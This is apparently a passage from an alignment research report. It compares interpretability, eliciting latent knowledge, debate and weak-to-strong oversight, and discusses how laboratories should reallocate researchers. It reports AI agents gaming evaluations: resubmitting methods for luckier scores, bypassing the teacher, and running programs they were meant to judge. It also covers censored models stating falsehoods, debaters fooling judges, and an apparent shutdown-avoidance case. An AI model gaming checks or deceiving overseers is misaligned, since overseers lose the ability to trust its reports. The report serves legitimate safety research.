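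The center now works on predicting a model's average behaviour from its weights. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) starts from a detector that scores a model's output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, so the average score over many inputs is the probability of catastrophe. The usual way to estimate an average is to run the model on a random sample, but this works badly for rare events. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, 10,000 random trials will miss it 99% of the time. A "mechanistic" estimate would instead follow how the weights transform the whole range of inputs, without assuming that unseen cases resemble those already seen. The center's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that such estimates can always do at least as well as sampling.

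There has been progress on simple cases. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports an estimate of a wide, untrained network's average output that is more accurate than sampling and doesn't require running the network. Hilton compares this to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the next step, handling what training adds to the weights, to be much harder. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports a setback for a stronger conjecture, that mechanistic estimates can always beat sampling by a certain margin. The researchers had achieved that margin for several kinds of problem, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample does not refute the original principle, which requires only that mechanistic estimates match sampling.

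None of this yet reveals what a trained language model knows. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that the center does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to find structure in a network and use it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag". In *returning to arc*, published in August 2026 when he came back to lead the center, Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely to be true, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena. This would allow gradient descent, the ordinary method of training networks, to find the explanations too.

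Christiano puts the chance of achieving the center's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. He also considers this work the most promising single backup plan if ordinary methods fail, though he isn't confident in the alternatives. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published in November, Patel (2026) summarises his view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

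The programme is more attractive than a 10% chance suggests, for two reasons. Christiano thinks that if it fails, there is a significant probability of finding out within six to twelve months, so a laboratory could invest in it without a long commitment. Groups could also easily divide the estimation work, with each studying a different kind of computation. But the work needs mathematicians, and a researcher who has spent three years training debaters may have little to contribute.

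### Contrast-consistent search

Empirical researchers have tried to do without human labels, because labels allow a human simulator to succeed. In 2022, Collin Burns, who later led the first weak-to-strong study, and his colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search. The method searches a model's activations for a feature that behaves like truth, using only the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

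For each question, the method builds two versions of a prompt, one that ends in "yes" and one that ends in "no", and records the model's activations for each. It subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" prompts from each "yes" prompt, and does the same for the "no" prompts. Otherwise a probe could simply detect which word came last. It then trains a linear probe that gives each version a score between 0 and 1. If *p*⁺ is the score for "yes" and *p*⁻ the score for "no", the loss for that pair is

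loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second stops the probe from scoring everything 0.5, because it is small only when one of the scores is near zero. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

Suppose the manager's program miscalculates overtime, although she believes that it is correct. The two statements are "the program calculates overtime correctly" and "the program does not calculate overtime correctly". Four possible probes would have these losses:

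| What the probe does | *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Accepts both statements | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| Tracks the truth | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Tracks the manager's opinion | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The loss rules out the first two probes but does not distinguish between the others. People's opinions are usually consistent too, so the search can still find a human simulator, even without labels. Swapping the two scores leaves the loss unchanged, so outside information is needed to determine which end of the scale means "true". The teacher's labels provided that information for the similar probe in weak-to-strong training.

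### An assistant trained without human labels

A newer method drops the probe and has the model label the data itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for the set of labels that makes most sense to the model as a whole. They score a candidate set *D* as

*U*(*D*) = α × *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*)

*P*(*D*) is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each label given all the other labels. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

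Suppose there are four solutions to maths problems to label. If the labels match whether each solution is correct, the model might give each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three, so *P* is 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42. Random labels, with a probability of 0.5 each, would give −2.77. Labelling everything "true" would be even more predictable, with *P* perhaps −0.04, but it produces contradictions wherever two solutions give different answers to the same problem. The search starts from about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time. After each change it repairs any contradictions, and it usually keeps the change only if the score improves.

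Models trained on these labels matched models trained on correct labels on tests of mathematical correctness and common misconceptions. They beat models trained on ordinary people's labels at judging which of two answers is more helpful and harmless. The results looked so good that Wen and colleagues suspected they had accidentally leaked the correct answers. They repeated the experiment with the correct labels removed from the files, and one of them replicated it independently with different code.

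The most relevant task for oversight was guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, because the model was much better at it than people. Five annotators got 60% of the test pairs right, while the unsupervised method got about 80%, the same as training on correct labels.

Wen and colleagues then had a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on the human labels that Anthropic uses in production. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the unsupervised assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

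This is an impressive result for a method that used no human labels, but it provides little evidence about hidden knowledge because the scores came from the production reward model of Claude 4 Opus. An assistant that was right where that reward model was wrong would not have scored any higher for it. The experiment shows that a pretrained model already contains good information about what a helpful assistant is like, a subject on which there is a lot of human writing.

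The method also depends on the wanted concept being the most natural one for the model. Wen and colleagues showed this by defining a good poem as one that mentions the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and the method did no better than guessing. That failure was harmless because they knew the right answers. It would be more dangerous if the model used a different concept that looked like the right one.

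### Three properties missing from the usual tests

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, February 2026) showed how easily this happens. Fabien Roger worked on both this study and the one with the unsupervised assistant. The researchers argue that the usual test sets are too easy in three ways: no feature stands out more than truth, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer that the model could know. They removed each of these advantages and tested prompting methods, contrast-consistent search and other probes on pretrained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They also tested easy-to-hard methods, which train a probe on simple labelled statements in the hope that it will generalise.

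First, they gave the models a feature more noticeable than truth. When a character in the prompt agreed at random with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two, so the loss seems to depend on how much the feature stands out to the model. Another test used the methods to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly all produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy, even though the prompt specified accuracy. A manager saying that she likes a program would be this sort of distraction.

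Next, they made one kind of example rare, as faults usually are in practice. The task was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. An easy-to-hard probe, trained instead on statements about which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. On maths, contrast-consistent search surprised the researchers by doing at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were, but it did much worse when every solution was right.

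The last test mixed maths with political value judgements with no objectively correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and middling ones to the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the scores came from the maths, where 50% would mean equal confidence on both. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with AUROCs above 0.8, but none got more than 60% of its variation from the maths. A manager using such a method could not tell whether a confident answer was based on knowledge.

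Averaging many probes helped in some cases, as did combining unsupervised and easy-to-hard training, but no technique was reliable across all three challenges. The study did not include fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods. It also left out the label search of Wen and colleagues, though it tested a prompting method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. The mixture of maths and politics was artificial enough that some methods just learned to tell the two apart. Still, the probes had an advantage they would lack in practice, because the researchers used correct answers to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's scale meant "true".

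The methods' output also doesn't show when they have failed. A laboratory would use them where it has no answers to compare with, and a probe that tracks the manager's opinion produces scores that look as clear-cut as those from a probe that tracks the truth.

### Models trained to censor themselves

Elicitation looks much easier when a model has learned the truth in plain words and later learned not to repeat it. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models from Chinese developers that refuse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or make false claims about them. The researchers did not have to train the models to be dishonest, so these models are more realistic than most of those used to test lie detectors. They occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently have some of the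 knowledge.

The researchers wrote 90 questions and collected more than 1,500 facts that good answers might include, using a Western model without this censorship and checking the facts with another. They then tried to get the facts out of two Qwen3 models. Three approaches worked best:

- **Plain continuation.** They left out the formatting that marks a conversation and had the model continue a document. In one version, the document describes a censored AI's answer and then introduces the answer of an "unbiased AI", which the model writes.
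- **Examples.** They put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the sensitive one.
- **Honesty training.** They fine-tuned the model on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with China.

Over ten attempts per question, the smaller model revealed 26% of the facts without help and 73% after honesty training. The honesty training data contained none of those facts, so the knowledge must already have been in the model. The first two approaches also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers presented the answers as another model's work, the same Qwen models were good at detecting their own falsehoods, almost as good as the uncensored model. When asked to confess directly, the smaller model reported falsehoods more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. No technique eliminated false answers.

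These results are the most encouraging in the field for a laboratory worried about models that hide things they could say, and the methods need few resources. But some of the methods may have worked by disrupting the censorship rather than by making the model honest. Even replacing the truthful examples with unrelated chat made answers more honest, as did fine-tuning on ordinary instructions.

The censored facts also differ from the vault's secret because people had written them down many times, so the model could reveal them by imitating a well-informed writer. But nobody has written down whether the manager's new payroll program calculates overtime correctly. If she asks the model to continue a report by an unbiased programmer, it may still act as a human simulator, reporting only what this better-qualified person would conclude.

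### Weak-to-strong training as elicitation

Burns and colleagues suspected that weak-to-strong training itself works by elicitation. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this for small networks that learn a reward. They represent each prompt and answer as a list *x* of *d* numbers, and assume that the true reward is a sum over *K* tasks:

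*r*(*x*) = *r*₁(θ₁ · *x*) + *r*₂(θ₂ · *x*) + … + *r*_K(θ_K · *x*)

Each task depends on how far *x* points in a single direction, θ. Pretraining gives the student a region of *s* dimensions that contains the direction for each task, but not the direction itself. The teacher has an almost exact estimate of the direction for one task and no information about the others. In training, the student generates examples mostly from the region for that task, the teacher scores them, and the student learns from a transformed version of the scores.

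Awano and Suzuki prove that the student then finds the direction in roughly *s*^1.5 steps, however large *d* is, and retains what it had learned about the other tasks as long as the network devotes enough neurons to them. In a simulation with *d* = 1,024 and *s* = 128, where *s*^1.5 is about 1,450, the student's alignment with the right direction was about 0.95 out of 1 after 10,000 steps, and what it had learned about a second task was intact. Ordinary fine-tuning on the true reward, with examples drawn from all 1,024 dimensions, had not fully taught the network the task after 20 million steps and had damaged what it had learned about the second one.

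In this model, the labels narrow down something the student has already partly learned, which fits the idea of elicitation well. But the guarantee covers only the easy part of the manager's problem. The student's error on the target task has a lower bound that depends partly on the teacher's own error. The student surpasses the teacher by keeping its other abilities, and the proof does not show that it corrects the teacher on the task being taught. The proof also assumes that the teacher is almost right. If the manager systematically approves programs that pass their tests, her labels point in a different direction, and the theorem does not rule out the student learning that direction. The results are also limited to two-layer networks and artificial data.

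If the theory carries over to language models, moving researchers from weak-to-strong training to eliciting latent knowledge would change their methods more than their subject.

### Checking success without an answer key

Success would mean that a reporter tells the truth where its supervisors would be confidently wrong. Average accuracy can hide failure in these cases. Suppose the manager judges 1,000 payroll programs and is right about 900. A perfect human simulator scores 90% overall and 0% on the 100 she gets wrong. A reporter that scores 92% overall may still be repeating her opinion on most of those 100. So experimenters should report accuracy on the cases where people err, including both faulty programs that she approves and sound ones that she rejects. If they included only the faulty ones, a reporter could score well by calling every program faulty.

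That test requires experts who know the right answers. On real tasks, where nobody knows them, researchers can still check how the reporter's answers change when they alter the task. For example, they could change a payroll program's overtime rule in a way that affects neither the screens nor the test results, then ask the reporter whether each version is correct. The two versions pay different amounts for the same hours, so a reporter that approves both must be wrong about at least one. A reporter that simulates the manager will approve both whenever she would approve the original, because she sees no difference between them. As a control, the researchers should also make harmless changes, such as renaming a variable, which should leave the answer unchanged.

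This applies the idea of the two worlds with identical footage to something a laboratory can build. However, a reporter might learn to recognise the marks of deliberate editing and still miss the faults that models introduce themselves. Researchers could therefore also record the reporter's answers about ordinary programs and wait for a year of overtime complaints.

A laboratory could decide in advance that elicitation passes if the reporter is right in at least 75% of the cases that people get wrong, across three subjects and three model sizes. The 75% threshold is arbitrary. The reporter should also be more accurate than the model's own answers when asked directly. The tests should cover prompts that contain a misleading opinion, training data with too few faulty examples, and questions that the model cannot answer, on which the reporter should express doubt.

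AI agents could search for methods that pass, as they did for weak-to-strong training, but more caution is necessary here. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had their agents work on failures such as deception and flattery because public benchmarks can measure them. They describe eliciting latent knowledge as hard to supervise. An agent that optimised against the edited programs might produce a very good detector of edits. People would have to keep inventing checks that the agents had not seen.

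Nobody has yet tested a method this way. The blog-post experiment comes closest, because the model knew more than the annotators and the researchers knew the truth. But its two answers were equally common, every pair had a right answer, and no prompt contained a confident wrong opinion. Adding such an opinion would be an easy first experiment.

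## Which failure points to which destination, and how much to move

If debate or weak-to-strong training fails by the standards proposed above, a laboratory should identify the cause before it reassigns anyone, because interpretability and elicitation would help with only some causes.

| Cause of the failure | What it implies | Experiment that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The strong model lacks the knowledge | Neither destination helps | Train the model on a few correct labels and see whether it still does badly on new questions |
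| The model has the knowledge, but weak labels do not draw it out | Elicitation gains, unless it fails for the same reason | Train copies of the model on correct labels, weak labels and no human labels, and test all three on the same questions |
| The debaters exploit the judge | Evidence from inside the model may help, and so may a better protocol | Have experts mark answers from several stages of training, then repeat the training with a detector and with a repaired protocol |
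| True arguments are too long to check | Elicitation gains in principle | Make the arguments longer while the model's own answers stay equally accurate |
| No ground truth exists to validate any method | All four programmes suffer | Have several experts answer separately and see whether they agree |

### Finding the cause

The check on the experts should come first, because the other experiments need correct answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) focuses on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Disagreement among experts is a sign of such a task, but agreement doesn't rule one out. The paper gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, most of whom believed that light waves travelled through a medium that does not exist.

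Bowkis and colleagues suggest two stand-ins for problems whose answers nobody knows. Researchers can use tasks that are easy for an expert to judge but not for a non-expert, or finished research projects whose results came out after the model's training data ends. In the first case, a senior programmer could mark the payroll programs while the manager supervises. Both stand-ins are imperfect because somebody did eventually know the answer. If debate, probes and elicitation all do well on one stand-in and badly on the other, the laboratory has learned more about its tests than about the methods.

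Researchers who have correct answers can test whether a model lacks knowledge or whether weak labels fail to elicit it. Suppose a student trained on the manager's marks judges 62% of new programs correctly, and the researchers then train a fresh copy on only 200 programs marked by experts. If that copy reaches 85%, it can hardly have learned programming from 200 examples, so most of the knowledge was already there. If it reaches 63% and improves only slowly with tens of thousands more labels, the labels are probably teaching it something new. A probe would then have no existing knowledge to detect, and the laboratory would do better to run the program on last year's payroll. This inference can be wrong if the model holds the knowledge in a form that a few hundred labels don't elicit.

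The strongest reason to move effort to elicitation is that the model knows things weak labels fail to draw out, but elicitation methods may have the same weakness. The student may have failed because it learned to predict the manager's opinion, and the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested were also easily distracted by an opinion in the prompt. So the researchers should add a confident wrong opinion to each question and run the proposed elicitation method on the same model. If the method's answers follow that opinion, moving effort to it gains nothing.

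When debaters exploit the judge, the judge's approval rises but experts find the answers no better. The laboratory can then test two remedies, giving each the same computing budget. In one run, the judge also sees a lie detector's score. In the other, the researchers fix the debate rules, as Kenton and colleagues did with word limits. Both runs should continue long enough for the debaters to find a way round the remedy. The detector will add little if the debaters believe their own bad arguments.

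The case for elicitation is different when true arguments are too long. UK AISI notes that a model may find it difficult to turn knowledge it acquired through heuristics into a deductive argument. A model that has read millions of programs might recognise a faulty overtime routine without being able to prove the fault to a judge. To test for this, researchers could spread a planted fault over two files, then 20, then 200. Each time, they would ask the model about the fault directly, in a setting where it has no reason to lie, and also hold debates about it. If the direct answers stay accurate while the debate verdicts fall towards chance, the length of the argument is the problem. That result would favour elicitation only in principle, because nobody yet has a method that keeps a model truthful when it has a reason to lie and nobody can check.

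### How many people to move

A cause gives the direction of a move but not its size. In the following example all the numbers are invented. A laboratory has 20 researchers, *n*₁ on oversight and *n*₂ on the destination. Each agenda's value is its promise, *p*, times the square root of the effort:

value = *p*₁√*n*₁ + *p*₂√*n*₂

Promise combines the chance that an agenda works with how much it would be worth. The square root stands for diminishing returns, so that four times as many people achieve twice as much. One more person adds about *p*/(2√*n*) to an agenda. At the best split, that person would add the same amount on either side, which gives

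*n*₁/*n*₂ = (*p*₁/*p*₂)²

If both agendas have a promise of 0.3, the best split is 50:50, or ten people each. If a finding then lowers the promise of oversight to 0.2, the squares are 0.04 and 0.09, so the best split is about 31:69 and four of the ten oversight researchers should move. But if the finding also lowers the promise of the destination to 0.2, as a finding that the model lacks the knowledge might, the best split is still 50:50 and nobody should move, although the laboratory's total value has fallen by a third.

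Moving four people in response to a modest change in promise raises the total only from 1.58 to 1.61, or 2%, because the first few people on any agenda do the most valuable work. Moving all ten would lower the total to 1.34, which is 15% worse than moving nobody.

The strength of the evidence matters much more. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, one weak negative result lowered the probability that debate can work from 0.5 to 0.33, which is the same proportional fall as a drop from 0.3 to 0.2. The stronger result lowered it to 0.11. The same proportional fall here would lower oversight's promise from 0.3 to about 0.07 and leave it with one researcher out of 20.

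The split also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If value rose with the 0.8 power of effort, so that doubling a team raised its output by 74%, the same finding would justify a split of 12:88. If the power were 0.25, so that doubling a team raised its output by only 19%, the split would be 37:63. Nobody has measured this power for alignment research, so a laboratory should try several values before relying on any one split.

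A bad result can even make a method more promising if it reveals an easy fix. The first debate-training runs at Google DeepMind collapsed because the critic's replies grew too long. A researcher who knew this could have added word limits in an afternoon, and would probably have achieved more by staying with debate than by moving to a probing team.

### What moves easily

Compute is the easiest resource to move, because the same processors can train debaters or record activations. Money is slower to move once a funder has committed it. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, offered one- to three-year interpretability grants of $300,000 to $1 million in 2026. The Alignment Project, an international research fund, is closed and unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, according to UK AISI's page for it. An academic group that decided to leave debate this autumn would have to look for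 funding elsewhere.

People are the slowest to move because some of what they know doesn't carry over to the new work. Suppose the four researchers in the example do half as much useful work in their first year at the destination. The laboratory's value for that year is 1.53, compared with 1.58 if they had stayed. After that, moving them adds only 0.03 a year, so the laboratory doesn't recover the first-year loss until about two years and eight months after the move began. For a change in promise of this size, the laboratory would do better to leave its researchers where they are and send new ones to the destination.

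New researchers are scarce too. Resolution, a non-profit announced in June 2026 by researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and the research group Timaeus, says a shortage of experienced people to found new teams is one thing stopping funders from spending their money. It does not plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and admits this may leave them with fewer opportunities.

Researchers outside the big companies also have trouble getting access to model internals. Debate experiments need only text, which any paying customer can get from the best public models, but probes need activations, which companies rarely share. UK AISI can give its grantees cloud computing and credits for commercial models, but the credits pay only for text. A university group that moves from debate to probing will therefore usually have to work with open-weight models, which are some months behind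 the best ones. Resolution expects companies to withhold their newest models from independent groups that have not invested heavily in security, and cites this as a reason to build one large organisation instead of several small ones.

### Work that belongs to both sides

Some projects can count as either oversight or elicitation. UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a page on its research agenda, describes training that aligns models without human labels as "unsupervised Scalable Oversight". A laboratory that moved a team from weak-to-strong training to this work might report a shift towards elicitation, but UK AISI would count the team under oversight both before and after.

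Debate research also has room for interpretability work. One of UK AISI's ideas for catching debaters that hold back is to look for signs in explanations of the model's internals. Another uses only behaviour. It freezes one debater, trains its opponent harder, and checks whether the frozen debater starts to lose. An interpretability researcher could work on the first idea while staying on the debate team. Schmidt Sciences also invites interpretability researchers to apply their lie detectors to AI debates.

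Such combinations are one reason Resolution exists. It expects that one partly successful line of research can often supply what another lacks, so that neither has to succeed completely. For example, debate is useless if its rules make honesty the best strategy but ordinary training never finds that strategy. Researchers who study how networks learn might show when training will find it.

This weakens the formula above, which adds the two agendas' values as if neither depended on the other. If each were worthless alone, the values would multiply, and the best split would be 50:50 however promising each agenda was. The true relationship is probably between these two cases, since probes are already useful without debate. The more a laboratory relies on combining the agendas, the fewer people it should move after a bad result in one of them.

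### Automated researchers and scarce tests

AI agents have made it very cheap to search for training methods that improve a measured score. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour through training. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, sent the model to a separate evaluator and then tried to improve on the score.

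Each problem had between three and five benchmarks. The evaluator measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed on each, and took the geometric mean. Because the geometric mean multiplies the shares together, a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. The best method for each problem scored between 26% (flattery) and 96% (reward hacking). Each of these methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

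Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems and gave them up to eight hours each. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for each researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than one researcher's eight hours.

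This worked because the problems, unlike scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, already had good tests. But Chen and colleagues found that methods optimised against a single benchmark did not generalise. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of the attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Anthropic reports that in the earlier weak-to-strong experiment, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge and read the results.

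Cheap agents also change the best allocation. If they multiply the output of everyone on an agenda by *m*, that agenda's share of effort should be proportional to *m* times the square of its promise. Suppose agents make weak-to-strong research four times as productive, because PGR gives them a number to improve, but don't speed up work at the destination. If oversight has a promise of 0.2 and the destination 0.3, the best split is 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 to 0.09, or 64:36 in favour of oversight. The bad news about oversight then no longer justifies moving effort away from it.

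That conclusion is only as reliable as PGR. A laboratory that allocates effort by productivity will drift towards problems it can score, even when they matter less. It would be safer to spend the agents' budget on measurable problems and have people build tests for the others. Anthropic expects evaluation, rather than ideas, to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. The experiments in the table of causes would be good work for people, because each turns a vague failure into a problem that agents can work on.

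Some oversight research may also be worth keeping whatever its score, because someone has to check the work that agents produce in interpretability or eliciting latent knowledge. An interpretability paper by an AI system raises the same checking problem as the payroll program. Anthropic suggests that better weak-to-strong methods could train agents to judge research that has no simple score, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing oversight methods are ready for this. Ten papers by copies of one agent may all depend on the same mistaken assumption, and a debate that checks the papers one at a time would miss it. Bowkis and colleagues also count dividing resources between research directions among the tasks that people judge badly and cannot easily supervise, so a laboratory that asks its agents how many people to move should not expect to be able to check the answer.

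### What funders and laboratories now prioritise

None of the main funders and laboratories treats oversight and interpretability as mutually exclusive. Google DeepMind gives the most detail in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), which reports that its oversight team puts most of its effort, and a growing share, into debate experiments. Its interpretability team has moved on from sparse autoencoders and now works on probes and "model forensics", which means finding out whether suspicious behaviour had a bad motive. In one case, a model that seemed to be protecting itself from shutdown had been confused by ambiguous instructions.

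Google DeepMind's larger change was to start working on the alignment of its current products. It used to avoid this work as a poor guide to future risks, but now has a team for it, partly because near-future Gemini models may do AI research themselves. Shah and Farquhar describe no separate programme on eliciting latent knowledge. A researcher leaving debate at the company may therefore be most likely to move to something other than interpretability or eliciting latent knowledge.

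Anthropic reported in October 2026 that interpretability had become an important part of how it assesses its models' alignment, and that all recent system cards, the reports that accompany its models, include interpretability evidence. That fits the evidence on audits, where an unreliable tool can still provide a useful lead. But in the same update, the company retired its public alignment goal, which included this work, while it reconsiders which goals are most effective.

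UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a broad portfolio, with first grantees chosen from more than 800 applicants and working in fields that include mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The fund totals £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Many of its suggested questions concern debate, but UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* says the amount of detail is not a ranking and mostly reflects what the institute and its collaborators had already worked on. UK AISI's undated statement *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* says the institute wants alignment methods that together solve three problems: rewarding behaviour that people cannot judge, using interpretability to rule out harmful patterns in the remaining errors, and getting a model's best performance when it helps people supervise. On that view,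 interpretability and getting a model's best performance do not make up for a failure of oversight.

Schmidt Sciences also supports both sides. Besides its interpretability grants, its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* covers oversight where people cannot directly evaluate whether a system is correct or safe. Its interpretability programme has a condition much like the ones proposed here. The pilot may lead to a much larger investment if it finds signs of progress, and the tools must outperform methods without access to the model's weights. However, the July competition, in which text alone did almost as well as probing, casts doubt on Schmidt Sciences' statement to applicants that probing was currently the best way to detect deception.

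Some of the money goes directly to tests. *Request for Proposals, Red Team, Lie Detection Competition* offered teams $10,000, plus $15,000 if they delivered a suitable set of lies that language models had told without being instructed to lie. That is cheap for something every lie detector needs. Spending more may not produce harder tests, however. Shah and Farquhar find that a project on evaluating alignment is usually either important or tractable, but not both.

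### Leaving early and leaving late

The table quantifies the two ways of being wrong. It gives the invented laboratory's total value when the destination has a promise of 0.3 and nobody loses time by moving.

| True promise of oversight | Move nobody | Move four of the ten | Move all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.90 | 1.86 | 1.34 |
| 0.20 | 1.58 | 1.61 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.34 |

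Moving four of the ten people never loses much. If the discouraging result was wrong and oversight is as promising as before, moving four loses 2% of what the laboratory could have achieved, and moving all ten loses 29%. Moving no one loses a lot only if oversight is nearly worthless, in which case the loss is about a sixth. An ambiguous result therefore justifies a small move at most, and closing a team requires evidence strong enough to bring the estimated promise of its work close to zero.

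The table leaves out some costs of leaving early. A laboratory that closes its team loses the code, the judges and the people who remember why the last protocol failed. Other laboratories will read the same paper, and if they all react by leaving, nobody will be left to notice if it was wrong. Resolution believes that safety research at the AI companies has already narrowed to too few approaches. A laboratory that sees its competitors leaving debate has some reason to stay, because each person still working on it will matter more.

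The main drawback of leaving late is lost time. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. A move that takes two years and eight months to make up for the work it displaces would come too late. This is a reason to leave at once if the evidence is strong, and to move only compute and new staff if it is weak.

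Delay does more harm when the failing method is already in use. If a laboratory trains a product with rewards from debate and the debaters have learned to fool the judge, every further week of training makes the product worse. But the laboratory can stop using debate for training the day it discovers the problem, and its researchers can keep studying debate.

A move away from debate need not be permanent, either. Anthropic used to check a sample of its training data against the principles it wants Claude to follow. It found nothing that its other reviews had missed, so it stopped checking routinely. It later repeated the check on new data, with the same result. A laboratory that gives up on debate could keep the code and one or two people who know how to run it, and repeat the decisive experiment with each new generation of models.
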